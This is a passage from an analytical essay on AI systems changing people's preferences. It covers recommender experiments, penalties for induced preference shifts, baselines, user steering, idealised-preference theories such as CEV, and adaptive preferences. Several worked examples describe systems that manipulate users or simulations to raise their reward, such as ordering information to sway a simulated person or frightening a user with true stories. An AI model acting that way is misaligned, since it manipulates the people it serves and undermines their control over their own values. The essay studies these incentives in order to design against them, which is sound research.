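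They also describe how stability could fail. Suppose the article that best suits a reader's present outlook is also the one most likely to radicalise her. A feed with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show it to her every time, causing harm as regularly as if it had planned to. They say a single example can prove a system unstable, but proving stability seems hard, and whether a system is stable is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

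The path-specific objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist. The calculation restarts at each step from his actual state, and the objective does not reward the system for the recovery that its silence would allow. The system therefore keeps him a conspiracy theorist, as a myopic system would, even though it never has an incentive to control what he believes.

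### Measuring the change and penalising it

Developers could instead estimate how much a system will change people's preferences and penalize the system for that change, whether or not it gains from it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before a new recommender is released.

They train a neural network to predict users' next clicks, using records of what an existing service showed its users and what each user clicked on. The network first estimates the user's tastes at that moment, and a fixed formula then converts those tastes into a probability of choosing each item. To predict clicks well over a whole history, the network has to learn how tastes change in response to what people see.

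The developers can then use the network to simulate users of a recommender that nobody has tried. The network estimates a user's tastes, the new recommender picks some items, the network simulates the user's choice among them, and that choice is added to the history for the next round. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how the new recommender would change users' tastes.

Carroll and colleagues judge the forecast by comparing it with a few "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to be harmful, instead of trying to define good changes. They treat large departures from these shifts as suspect. One safe shift is no change, so that users keep their initial tastes. Another, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would happen if the recommender picked items at random.

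They measure the gap by scoring the same clicks twice, once by the person's current tastes and once by her initial ones. Their model represents her tastes and each item as arrows, and engagement is high when the two point the same way. If both arrows have length 1, an item that exactly matches her current tastes scores 1. The same item scores 0 by her initial tastes if they pointed at right angles to the item's arrow, and −1 if they pointed the opposite way. A recommender that has greatly changed her tastes will score well by her current tastes and badly by her initial ones.

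The penalised recommender scores each item a user chooses by her current tastes, by her initial tastes, and by the tastes she would have had with the random recommender, and it maximises the sum of the three scores. The researchers tested it on simulated users whose tastes changed according to an adapted version of the chosen-preferences model, in which people adopt outlooks they expect to be easy to satisfy. They also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender could gain by moving people towards those tastes. The table shows average totals over a simulated history.

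| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into a narrow range of tastes far from their original ones. Users' eventual choices scored −0.08 when judged by their original tastes. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 but cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it willingly.

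The penalised system unsurprisingly has the highest sum, since the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The simulation does show that training can find such a policy, and that users need not lose everything they currently enjoy. It also shows that the penalty has a drawback for users. Their tastes still changed somewhat under the long-horizon penalised system, but the recommender partly served their old tastes, and the items they chose suited their initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

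Those figures come from a recommender trained on the simulated users themselves, and the researchers scored it using the users' true tastes. Real developers would have only the learned network, so Carroll and colleagues also used the network for both training and evaluation. The penalised system still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised system's sum as 7.17, more than twice its true value. Measured by the tastes people would have had under a random recommender, the unpenalised system's true score was −1.83, but the network estimated it as 1.48. A developer who relied on the network would have picked the right system but badly underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one.

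Errors could be larger with real people. The method needs a correct formula for how tastes produce clicks, though it still worked fairly well with one deliberately wrong formula. Developers could check its predictions of clicks, but not its estimates of tastes, because they would have no record of users' real tastes. The researchers also warn that by "preferences" they mean momentary tastes, which may not reflect what someone wants in the long run. A recommender could leave a user's taste in videos alone while slowly changing her idea of a good life, without triggering the penalty.

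### Judging by how people would have changed anyway

The score by tastes under a random recommender can also serve as a whole objective. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define a *natural-shift* objective, which evaluates each step by the cognitive states the person would probably have been in at that time if the system had done nothing:

sum over all steps t, and over all θ, of P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

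Judging each step by the preferences a person would have had by then if left alone avoids much of the lock-in that comes from judging every step by their initial preferences. Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. Left alone, he would return to his natural state by the second step, so the objective uses the conspiracy theorist's scores for the first step and the natural Bob's scores after that. The best policy is to show him one more theory and then stop. This delays his recovery by one step, whereas the initial-preference objective would prevent it altogether.

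But the natural-shift objective can still lead a system to change people, because the scores come from someone who has not experienced the system's effects. Without his assistant, Derek would keep dreaming of being a poet but never become one. The objective therefore scores every step by that ambition, and the best policy is to push him into a life he will hate. Similarly, the news reader would have kept trusting the service if she had seen only ordinary news. The objective therefore uses her trusting scores throughout, and the best policy is to show her only clickbait, as it is under the initial-preference objective.

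Carroll and colleagues next consider forbidding all influence. Their constrained objective maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that don't influence the person relative to the inaction baseline. This rules out most of what people want from an assistant. Because a person's cognitive state includes their beliefs, a tutor would break the rule by teaching them anything. Like ParetoUD, the constraint would forbid nudging Diana to exercise or keeping a man out of compulsive gambling. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

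A looser constraint allows some influence but limits the amount. *Constructive Alignment* proposes comparing, at each step, a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy. Each difference must stay below a maximum, and their sum over the whole period must stay within a separate limit. For education, the reference could be a good human tutor instead of silence, so the constraint would let an AI tutor teach.

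The budget limits lasting changes more strictly than it may seem to. Suppose developers measure someone's interest in politics on a scale from 0 to 100 and set a budget of 50. If the system permanently raises her interest by one point, the sum grows by one at every step and the budget runs out after 50 steps. A ten-point swing that fades within four steps uses less than the full budget. The limit also compares *expected* preferences, so influence in opposite directions can cancel out. A system equally likely to push someone to the left or to the right could leave her expected position unchanged and use none of its budget. *Constructive Alignment* suggests other ways to measure the difference, and comparing whole distributions would catch this case. The paper leaves the size of the budget, the choice of measure and the reference policy to developers.

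### What counts as leaving people alone

All these methods compare what the system does to people with what would have happened otherwise. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how someone's tastes would develop if she could see and take in everything available and chose freely. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they approximate the baseline with a random recommender, whose selections at least aren't aimed at changing anyone's tastes.

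People change their behaviour in response to a random recommender, however. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, in which 2 million users got a random feed for a month while 6 million kept the usual personalised one. The random feed reduced time on the platform by 35%. Users whose feeds had contained the largest number of hateful posts against minorities saw about half as many. Those whose feeds had contained the fewest saw about 13 in a month instead of 10, because a random feed shows people things they had avoided. In a survey, the users most affected by the change said they had spent more time on other apps, where other algorithms chose what they saw.

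A random feed also draws on videos that creators made for an audience the ordinary algorithm had assembled. Only 1% of users got the random feed, so it had little effect on what creators made. In a world without recommenders, they might have made different videos.

Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups afterwards, in a survey large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. Users with random feeds also became 18% more likely to share a hateful post when they saw one, which suggests that they looked for what they already liked. She concludes that people's behaviour on the platform depends mostly on tastes they already have. If she is right, those tastes are stable in the way path-specific objectives require, and the feed influences them less than the simulations assume. But these users had already been exposed to the personalised feed,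 and a month without it may not reveal its earlier effects on them.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) points to a likely reason. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. The political shift was in opinions about particular issues, and neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt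 towards the other side.

This asymmetry is a problem if developers want to measure the natural course of a person's preferences by turning the system off. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts someone follows, and the algorithm helped to choose those accounts. Developers would observe how people develop after years with the system, not how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues' method has the same problem, since its records come from people who were already using a recommender. A penalty for departing from that baseline could preserve changes that an earlier system caused.

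Developers could in principle measure the baseline accurately, perhaps by studying people who have just joined a service, but even an accurate baseline may be a bad one. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that comparison with no intervention is unsuitable where people's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, as with addiction, violence and discrimination. A woman who grows up being told that she is bad at mathematics may come to prefer other subjects without any influence from an assistant. An assistant that encouraged her in mathematics would score badly for moving her away from that baseline, while one that confirmed her low opinion of herself might score well. Developers could correct this by choosing a different baseline, such as the influence of an encouraging teacher, but they would then be deciding what she should want, which these methods were meant to avoid.

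### Users who steer the system themselves

Many users try to influence what a system learns about them, for example by not clicking on things they don't want to see more of. If users could steer an algorithm reliably, developers might not need to decide what counts as undue influence.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when such steering is worth the effort. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate side decides whether to start listening to what the service recommends, and her impulsive side decides how long to continue, which is longer when the singer is playing. The service maximises listening time, so it recommends the singer unless the user gives it a reason not to. Many other users like the singer without reservation.

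She can refuse to listen whenever the singer comes up. This tells the service what kind of user she is, but she loses whatever she would have enjoyed in the meantime. If r_calm and r_singer are what each is really worth to her, refusing pays only if

number of recommendations she looks ahead > r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer)

Suppose calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8. The threshold is 5. Over five recommendations, accepting the singer every time gives her 5 × 8 = 40, while refusing once and getting calm music from then on gives her 4 × 10 = 40. If she looks further ahead than that, she steers the service. If she doesn't, she listens to the singer and the service gets what it wants. (Shirali models foresight as a gradual discount on later rewards, which gives the same threshold.)

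A button for expressing disinterest would make this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because she could identify herself without giving up everything the service offers in the meantime. Suppose she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button reduces her value by 1. She can press it and still accept the singer almost half the time, which gives her about 4 − 1 = 3 at the first step instead of 0 and lowers the threshold from 5 to 3.5.

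Some newer recommenders let people state what they want in words. *SteerEval* (2026) tests systems that keep a written profile of each user, by editing the profile to ask for more or less of a certain kind of item. The systems mostly kept what they already knew about the user's other preferences. This is encouraging for user control, since a request for fewer horror films need not erase everything else a service has learned. However, *SteerEval* measures only whether the rankings follow the request, not whether people are later glad they made it.

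In Shirali's model, users know what each item is worth to them, and those values don't change while they use the service. The model therefore leaves out the influence that the other methods in this section try to prevent. If weeks of hearing the singer raised the value of the songs from 8 to 9.5, the user would have to look 20 recommendations ahead instead of 5 for refusing to be worthwhile. If the value rose above 10, she would prefer the singer even while working and would have no reason to steer the service.

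## What a person would want if informed and rational

People often want something only because they are mistaken about it. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) gives the example of wanting to drink from a glass until you learn that it holds poison. He also describes a philosopher whose desire to become a lifeguard weakens when he learns that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. In each case the later desire seems better, apparently because it is better informed. Idealised preferences extend this idea to everything a person wants. They are what she would want under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning.

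Designing an AI system to pursue what people would want if they were informed and rational appeals to developers because the system might then gain nothing by manipulating people. If Alice's assistant talks her out of caring about her health, her actual preferences change, but what she would want if she knew all the facts and thought clearly might stay the same. Whether it does depends on what counts as being informed and rational, and the main proposals define this differently because they try to solve different problems.

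### Four ways to idealise

The American philosopher Roderick Firth wanted to explain how a moral statement could be true whoever makes it and still be related to how people react. In a 1952 article, he proposed that an act is right if any "ideal observer" would react to it with a certain kind of approval. This observer is an otherwise normal human being who knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal interests or passions directed at particular people. Norlin (1995) compares theories of this type with a standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Firth's procedure produces a moral verdict, which leaves open most of what Alice wants for herself.

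Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes a test for which of a person's desires are rational. Brandt thought that many desires come from false beliefs, unusual early experiences or the pressures of a particular culture. In his test, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person starts with all her current desires and brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect what she wants. Nobody may praise, shame or reward her along the way. A man who has avoided the sea since a bad childhood experience might lose his aversion this way. Brandt counts as rational the desires that survive and any new ones the process produces.

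Brandt limited the facts to those supported by publicly available evidence and the science of the person's day. Loeb objected that this makes what is good for someone depend implausibly on when she lives.

Peter Railton noticed a different difficulty. An informed person does not need everything an uninformed one needs. A lost hiker should want a map, but a version of her who knew everything would have no use for one. In two papers from 1986, Railton therefore asked what the informed version, as an adviser, would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie has an upset stomach and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. This Lonnie isn't thirsty, but he would want the first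 one to want clear liquids.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) seeks an objective for a machine so powerful that people might never get the chance to correct it. He begins with an invented character, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

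Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. The machine starts with a model of each person's mind and works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It acts on the wishes that agree with one another. It weighs how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity could block a weak and confused preference of 60%. The machine would first work out what program people would want it to run, and that program might replace CEV altogether.

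Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person might turn out to want any of several things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred will complain whether or not he gets a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. If spread and muddle are too great, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

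### One set of facts, many descriptions

In a 1988 article on Brandt, the philosopher David Velleman argued that the question of what a person would want if she knew the facts may have no single answer. She can't consider a fact without representing it in words, pictures or figures, and different representations of the same fact can affect her desires differently. Brandt asks her to represent the facts in an ideally vivid way, but this doesn't determine which representation she should use.

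A 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and others shows how much wording can affect a choice. People chose between surgery and radiation as treatments for lung cancer. When they read the chances of surviving each treatment, 18% chose radiation. When they read the same figures as chances of dying, 44% did, though both versions were accurate and complete.

Defining an ideally informed person as someone who has every accurate representation of the facts probably works for the cancer figures, since a patient who sees both versions can tell that they describe the same risk. It works less well for a fact like what it is to grow old without children. People could go on describing that forever, through statistics, novels and conversations with the old, so no one could be given a complete set of descriptions. Developers also cannot simply exclude descriptions that move a person too much, because they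 would first need to know how much the fact *ought* to move her, which the procedure was supposed to determine.

### Whether anyone could compare every possible life

An informed self who recommends one life over another has to know what both would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument by considering the ways the informed self might get this knowledge.

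If the advisor only hears about the lives, he misses whatever people can learn only by experience. He could instead live them all, one after another. But a person who remembers twenty other lives can't find out what it is like to live one in ignorance of the rest. Sobel's example is an Amish person whose limited knowledge of other ways of life is part of what that life is like. Finally, the advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all his memories at the end. He would then remember having judged the Amish life by Amish standards and a banker's life by a banker's, but he could not tell from the memories alone which judgement to accept.

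Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as that between a religious life and a secular one, where each option would change what the person values. Norlin contrasts such choices with choosing peach ice cream over licorice, which leaves your tastes as they were. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, and an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own from which to prefer one. Norlin doubts that Rosati proves such an advisor impossible, and thinks she shows only that trying to imagine him leads to trouble.

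Much of this depends on requiring the person to be fully informed. Norlin points out that a theory could ask only for what the person is capable of knowing, and Murphy (1999) suggests that a more modest requirement might escape the objections. A less demanding advisor could also decline to rank some lives. One reader of Gwern's post remarked that he could easily judge a day with a good book to be better than a day of being beaten up by baboons. Gwern correctly answered that solving an easy case doesn't give you a method for all of them. But another reader suggested that when a person's informed selves disagree, we can say that neither life is better for her. An assistant could still help her avoid options that are clearly worse.

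A comment under the forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently by Yudkowsky, rejects the assumption that the advisor must live the lives. A machine could instead predict how a person would react to each life and let her present values judge the prediction. For example, he would think heroin a wonderful idea if he were an addict, but he doesn't want his knowledge of that to count as a reason for giving him some. This approach avoids having to remember too many lives, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on the values the person has when the process starts.

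### Advice from a stranger

Even if the experts could describe a fully informed Alice, the actual Alice might ask why she should care what this other woman wants. A person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want her to. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with something she can care about, and that what an informed advisor wants for her may not. In one case Norlin reports, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and will want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care about the advice.

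Murphy compares this with a familiar objection to the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls derived principles of justice from a contract that imaginary people would sign, and critics asked why such a contract should bind real people. Murphy also quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If so, the advisor may lack the things that made the person's life matter to her.

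Sarch (2010) argues against the premise that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it, and finds that none of Rosati's five main arguments for it succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, accepts more of Rosati's view. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and so ignore their ideals about who to become. Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among a person's motives. This reply helps if a person wishes she were kinder, since an empathetic advisor then partly reflects her own ideals, but it doesn't help if she is content as she is.

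For Yudkowsky, the problem is how far to extrapolate a person's wishes. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, and no one should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a machine with a genie's powers. He thinks a genie that warned Fred his wish was dangerous, and then granted it because he insisted, would not be helping him.

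So the machine may overrule Fred, but Yudkowsky tries to limit when it can. The further an extrapolated self is from the present person, the less its positive instructions should count, though its warnings should lose less weight. If our distant descendants would very probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that is a decent reason to stop people destroying cheesecake but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it. This seems sensible, but later in the essay Yudkowsky reclassified such rules as guesses that need not be built in from the start.

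David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise desires in a 2005 article, which a reader quotes under Gwern's post. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, improving the conditions under which people form desires makes sense if desires are evidence of some independent good, but it is hard to see what the improvement is for if desires determine what is good. Treating preferences as evidence avoids this puzzle, though developers then need some idea of what the good is to tell which conditions make the evidence better.

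### Desires that somebody has already shaped

The narrowest kind of idealisation corrects a person's beliefs and leaves her basic values alone. In the procedure Yudkowsky's comment describes, a machine would model how a person makes decisions, separate what she values for its own sake from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and rerun the decision. Someone about to drink a glass of bleach by mistake would then choose water.

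Asking what a person would want if informed and rational would undo one sort of manipulation. If an assistant had persuaded Alice that burgers were healthy, correcting that belief would lead her to choose healthier food, because she still wanted to eat well. But if the assistant had made her stop caring about her health, she would ask for the burger even if she knew all the facts. Brandt faced the same problem with upbringing. He defines a desire as rational if no amount of reflection would remove it, however the person acquired it, so sufficiently thorough indoctrination would pass his test, and adaptive preferences could too.

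Broader versions also consider what kind of person someone wants to be. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, though he says he is protecting others. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If we extrapolate a Fred with less hatred, he is horrified by the plan, so murdering Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

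The result depends on Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred, which other people can also shape. Suppose a charismatic friend had taught him years ago that a real man never forgives. Fred would then be ashamed of his occasional sympathy for Steve and want to be rid of it. The same procedure, applied just as carefully, would remove the sympathy and leave the hatred.

### Two fair orders with opposite results

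If information is allowed to change basic desires, the order in which it arrives can matter. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing someone, starting with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ending with "stubborn" and "envious". Others heard the same list backwards and formed a worse impression. Order could plausibly affect what people want from their lives too, but the experiment doesn't show how far, because it tested only quick judgements of a stranger.

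Suppose Nora is undecided between joining a rural religious community and staying in the city. Her preference score starts at zero. A positive score means she prefers the community, and a negative score means she prefers the city. To find out what she would want if informed, developers simulate her and give the simulation an accurate, vivid account of each life. An account moves her score 4 points towards the life it describes, but only 2 if she already leans towards the other life, because she has begun to see things from that life's perspective.

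| Order | Start | After the first account | After the second account | Informed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, then city | 0 | +4 | +2 | Join the community |
| City, then community | 0 | −4 | −2 | Stay in the city |

Either order looks fair. One developer might start with the community because it is unfamiliar and should be considered before the comparisons begin. Another might start with the city to give Nora something to compare the community with. She gets the same information both ways. Going over it repeatedly, as Brandt recommends, makes the disagreement worse. Each further round moves her 2 points further toward the side she is already on, so after five rounds she is at +10 or −10.

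A critic could say that Nora's sensitivity to order is irrational, and that idealising her should remove it. The critic has a good case when it comes to beliefs. Suppose she starts with even odds that she would be happy in the community, one piece of evidence triples the odds, and another, independent piece halves them. The odds end up at 3 to 2 whichever piece comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A process that corrects only beliefs, using a rule like this, need not depend on order.

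Desires are harder to handle. If the second account affects Nora less because she has stopped listening, that is a fault, and without it she would return to zero either way. But the first account may have given her a new concern, such as a love of quiet, and the city may really appeal to her less as a result. To call this a mistake, developers would need a view about how the account should have affected her. If they correct only beliefs, they leave in place any basic values that somebody has already manipulated, but if they let those values develop, they give power to whoever plans the development.

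Under CEV, Nora's volition has spread, meaning that its extrapolation could go either way. In such cases, Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave the options open and wait for people to decide. That seems right here, since Nora can choose for herself. To detect the spread, however, the machine must try both orders. With ten accounts there are 3,628,800 orders, even before varying how long she rests between them or whom she talks to. Somebody has to decide which of these variations are fair and how many must produce the same result.

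*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a parliament instead. The machine would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them would act as delegates who vote and trade with one another. This gives a result even when the delegates disagree. But if two-thirds of Nora's delegates happened to hear about the community first, the community would win. A reader of the post also asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody regards voting as a final solution to conflicts between people.

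Suppose the system carrying out the extrapolation is also rewarded for satisfying the result. It can earn 10 points by settling Nora in the community but only 6 by improving her life in the city, so its best strategy is to describe the community first. This influences a simulation of Nora without telling her anything false. The system doesn't have to influence the real Nora, because it can cite the simulation's outcome as what she really wants.

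If the developers fixed the order in advance, the learning process would be uninfluenceable in the sense described earlier, but they would be choosing Nora's verdict for her, perhaps without knowing it. Drawing the order at random would leave her verdict to chance, and a developer who could repeat the draw until he liked the answer would again be choosing it for her.

Yudkowsky concedes that programmers have to choose the starting definition of volition, and that different reasonable definitions might lead to different end states, each best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as people end up somewhere good to live. He considers a possible safeguard, a broad-minded "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He worries that the judge would be too easily shocked, as an American of 1800 would have been by the America of 2000. The judge could also be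 too easily won over, which is just as worrying, since someone must decide what the judge sees first.

### Starting from people as they were before

A natural reply is that the extrapolation should start from Alice as she was before she had an assistant. The assistant can't change the past, so it couldn't get a more convenient starting point by altering her present desires. Unlike an assistant that obeys her old preferences, this one would allow for the ways she would have learned and changed her mind.

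Starting from what Alice wanted before she had the assistant removes one important way of cheating, but that starting point isn't uncorrupted, because advertisements, news feeds and perhaps another company's chatbot had already influenced her. A child born after everyone has assistants has no preferences from before assistants to start from. Extrapolating from infancy is not much help because, as Yudkowsky points out, nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should grow into an adult human. That expectation comes from the baby's genes and parents.

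Going back to a person's earlier preferences also discards changes that the person has good reason to keep. Suppose Alice had a daughter two years after she started using the assistant. The earlier Alice had no preference for this child over any other she might have had, and reading a complete description of the girl might not have made Alice love her. Her love came from living with her daughter. An extrapolation could include that experience, but Alice was using the assistant at the time, so the developers would have to separate the assistant's influence from everything else that happened.

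CEV has this difficulty on a larger scale, because it extrapolates how people would develop together and predicts what they would come to regret. The machine's own decisions would be among the main causes of that future, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was still trying to stop this from becoming an infinite recursion. Developers could leave the machine out of the imagined future, but then the extrapolated people would be deciding the behaviour of a machine they had never lived with.

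In practice, developers would also have limited records of the earlier Alice, and would fill the gaps partly by asking the present one. If the assistant had changed how she remembers her old wishes, their estimate of her starting point would be wrong, even though the assistant could not change the starting point itself. Whatever date they started from, they would still have to choose an order.

### Why the right target does not protect the actual person

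Suppose all these difficulties were solved, and developers knew exactly which preferences a person ought to be judged by. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective *privileged reward*. It scores every step by one special cognitive state, θ*:

R_θ*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ*(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … (H terms in all)

They place CEV in this family, along with methods that try to correct for cognitive biases. They accept the objective if a θ* that leads to good behaviour can be found, but they think finding one is hard in complex settings. Their formal comparison also covers only states that the person could actually reach, which they note may exclude the ideals of Firth and Yudkowsky.

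Even with the right θ*, the formula does not reward the system for bringing the person closer to it. Her actual cognitive state affects the total only through her actions, so the system will change that state whenever doing so increases the total as measured by θ*.

For example, suppose informed Alice would value each healthy meal at 10 and each fast-food meal at 0. If her assistant encourages her gently, she eats well at 60 of her next 100 meals, for a total of 600. If it sends her a constant stream of true stories about heart disease, she eats well at 90 of them, for a total of 900. But by then she cares about little except avoiding illness, unlike informed Alice. The assistant scores higher under θ* even though it has moved her preferences away from θ*.

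It is fair to respond that informed Alice would hate to see herself living in fear, so a correct target would take the fear into account. But this objective, like the initial-preference one, leaves out what the actual Alice has come to want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people's reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Railton's theory already has something like this, since his advisor is asked what the actual person should want.

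Even then, the system might still frighten her. If informed Alice deducts 2 points per meal for the fear, frightening her is worth 700, which is still more than encouragement. If she deducts 4, it is worth 500, which is less than encouragement. An ideal self can, without contradiction, judge that the actual self is better off with preferences the ideal self doesn't share. In Carroll and colleagues' own example, a system moves Derek, the would-be poet, away from θ*.

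People who think θ* is correct may accept this drawback for the sake of what matters most. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* holds instead that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it had you never led it. If that is right, it is a mistake to score Derek's years as a poet by the standards of someone who never lived them.

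This objective gives no independent weight to the actual person's complaints. If θ* is right, the system can ignore them without doing worse by that standard. But if the developers are wrong about θ*, her complaints may be the best evidence of the mistake, and a system that treats θ* as settled has no incentive to leave her able or willing to complain.

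## Which changes of preference are acceptable

Good teachers and old friends change what people want, and people pay therapists to do the same. A ban on all influence would rule out this kind of help too, so developers need some way to tell it from manipulation. Philosophers also debate cases with no manipulator, in which people stop wanting what they can't have.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they must be sour. Jon Elster used the fable as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is partly a criticism of utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Suppose a farmer fences off the grapes. By that standard the fox loses nothing, since he doesn't want any. But he stopped wanting them because he expected never to get them, so the fence looks harmless partly because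 it helped change what he wants.

Aesop's fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. A fox who knows that the grapes are sweet but has lost interest in them is a harder case, because he has made no mistake and has what he wants. A Stoic who trains himself to want less ends up in the same condition. Elster called the Stoic's method character planning and thought it compatible with freedom, because the Stoic decides what to want. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes without his noticing.

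The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to severe deprivation, which people may come to accept because they see no prospect of anything else. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished, and did not protest, until a government programme encouraged them to. Because their discontent then grew, an AI system trained on their approval might have learned to avoid such programmes. Sen and Nussbaum would instead judge a policy by what it enables people to do and be, such as being well nourished, even if nobody has asked for it.

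Not every adaptive preference is suspect. A dancer whose injured knee ends her career may come to love teaching, and it would be odd to discount that love because she would never have formed it with a healthy knee. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection, but concedes that not just any reflection will do, since someone could reflect and still endorse circular preferences.

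The philosopher Ben Colburn thinks adaptive preferences are faulty because they always have a cause that the person is unaware of. In his view, this undermines her autonomy, since she has not decided on the preference for herself. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with such preferences. Bruckner has a point, because few people could explain where their sense of humour came from, and nobody thinks it defective for that reason.

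The history of a preference still matters as evidence. If a fox walks away from grapes he has tasted, we learn something about the grapes, but if he could never reach them, we mostly learn that they were too high. But this history doesn't settle how much the preference should count now. A woman whose parents forced her to practise the piano may love it at forty, and ignoring that love would not undo what they did.

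Whether it was acceptable to change a person's preference is a separate question from whether to respect the new preference. Developers could forbid an assistant from creating a taste by deception, yet want it to respect that taste once the person has it. They would have to prevent the assistant from earning more reward by satisfying the new taste, because that would give it an incentive to create the taste.

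### Asking people in advance

Maya and Leo are two hypothetical people whose preferences change over a year. Maya is fourteen and finds music boring until her teacher plays her a piece she can't get out of her head. By summer she practises the cello every day and would hate to stop. Leo starts using a social media feed to keep up with local news. The company has trained the feed to hold his attention, and angry posts hold it best. A year later he looks for things to be angry about and thinks calmer people aren't paying attention. Both are getting more of what they now want, but most people would approve of the teacher and not of the feed.

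One explanation is that Leo never agreed to the change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, about what preferences to have, from "preference-change preferences", about how preferences form. Someone with racist instincts may have a meta-preference to be rid of them. She might be happy to lose them by getting to know more people, but not because someone slipped a drug into her coffee. Franklin and colleagues think both kinds matter, because a person can want a change and still object to how it happened.

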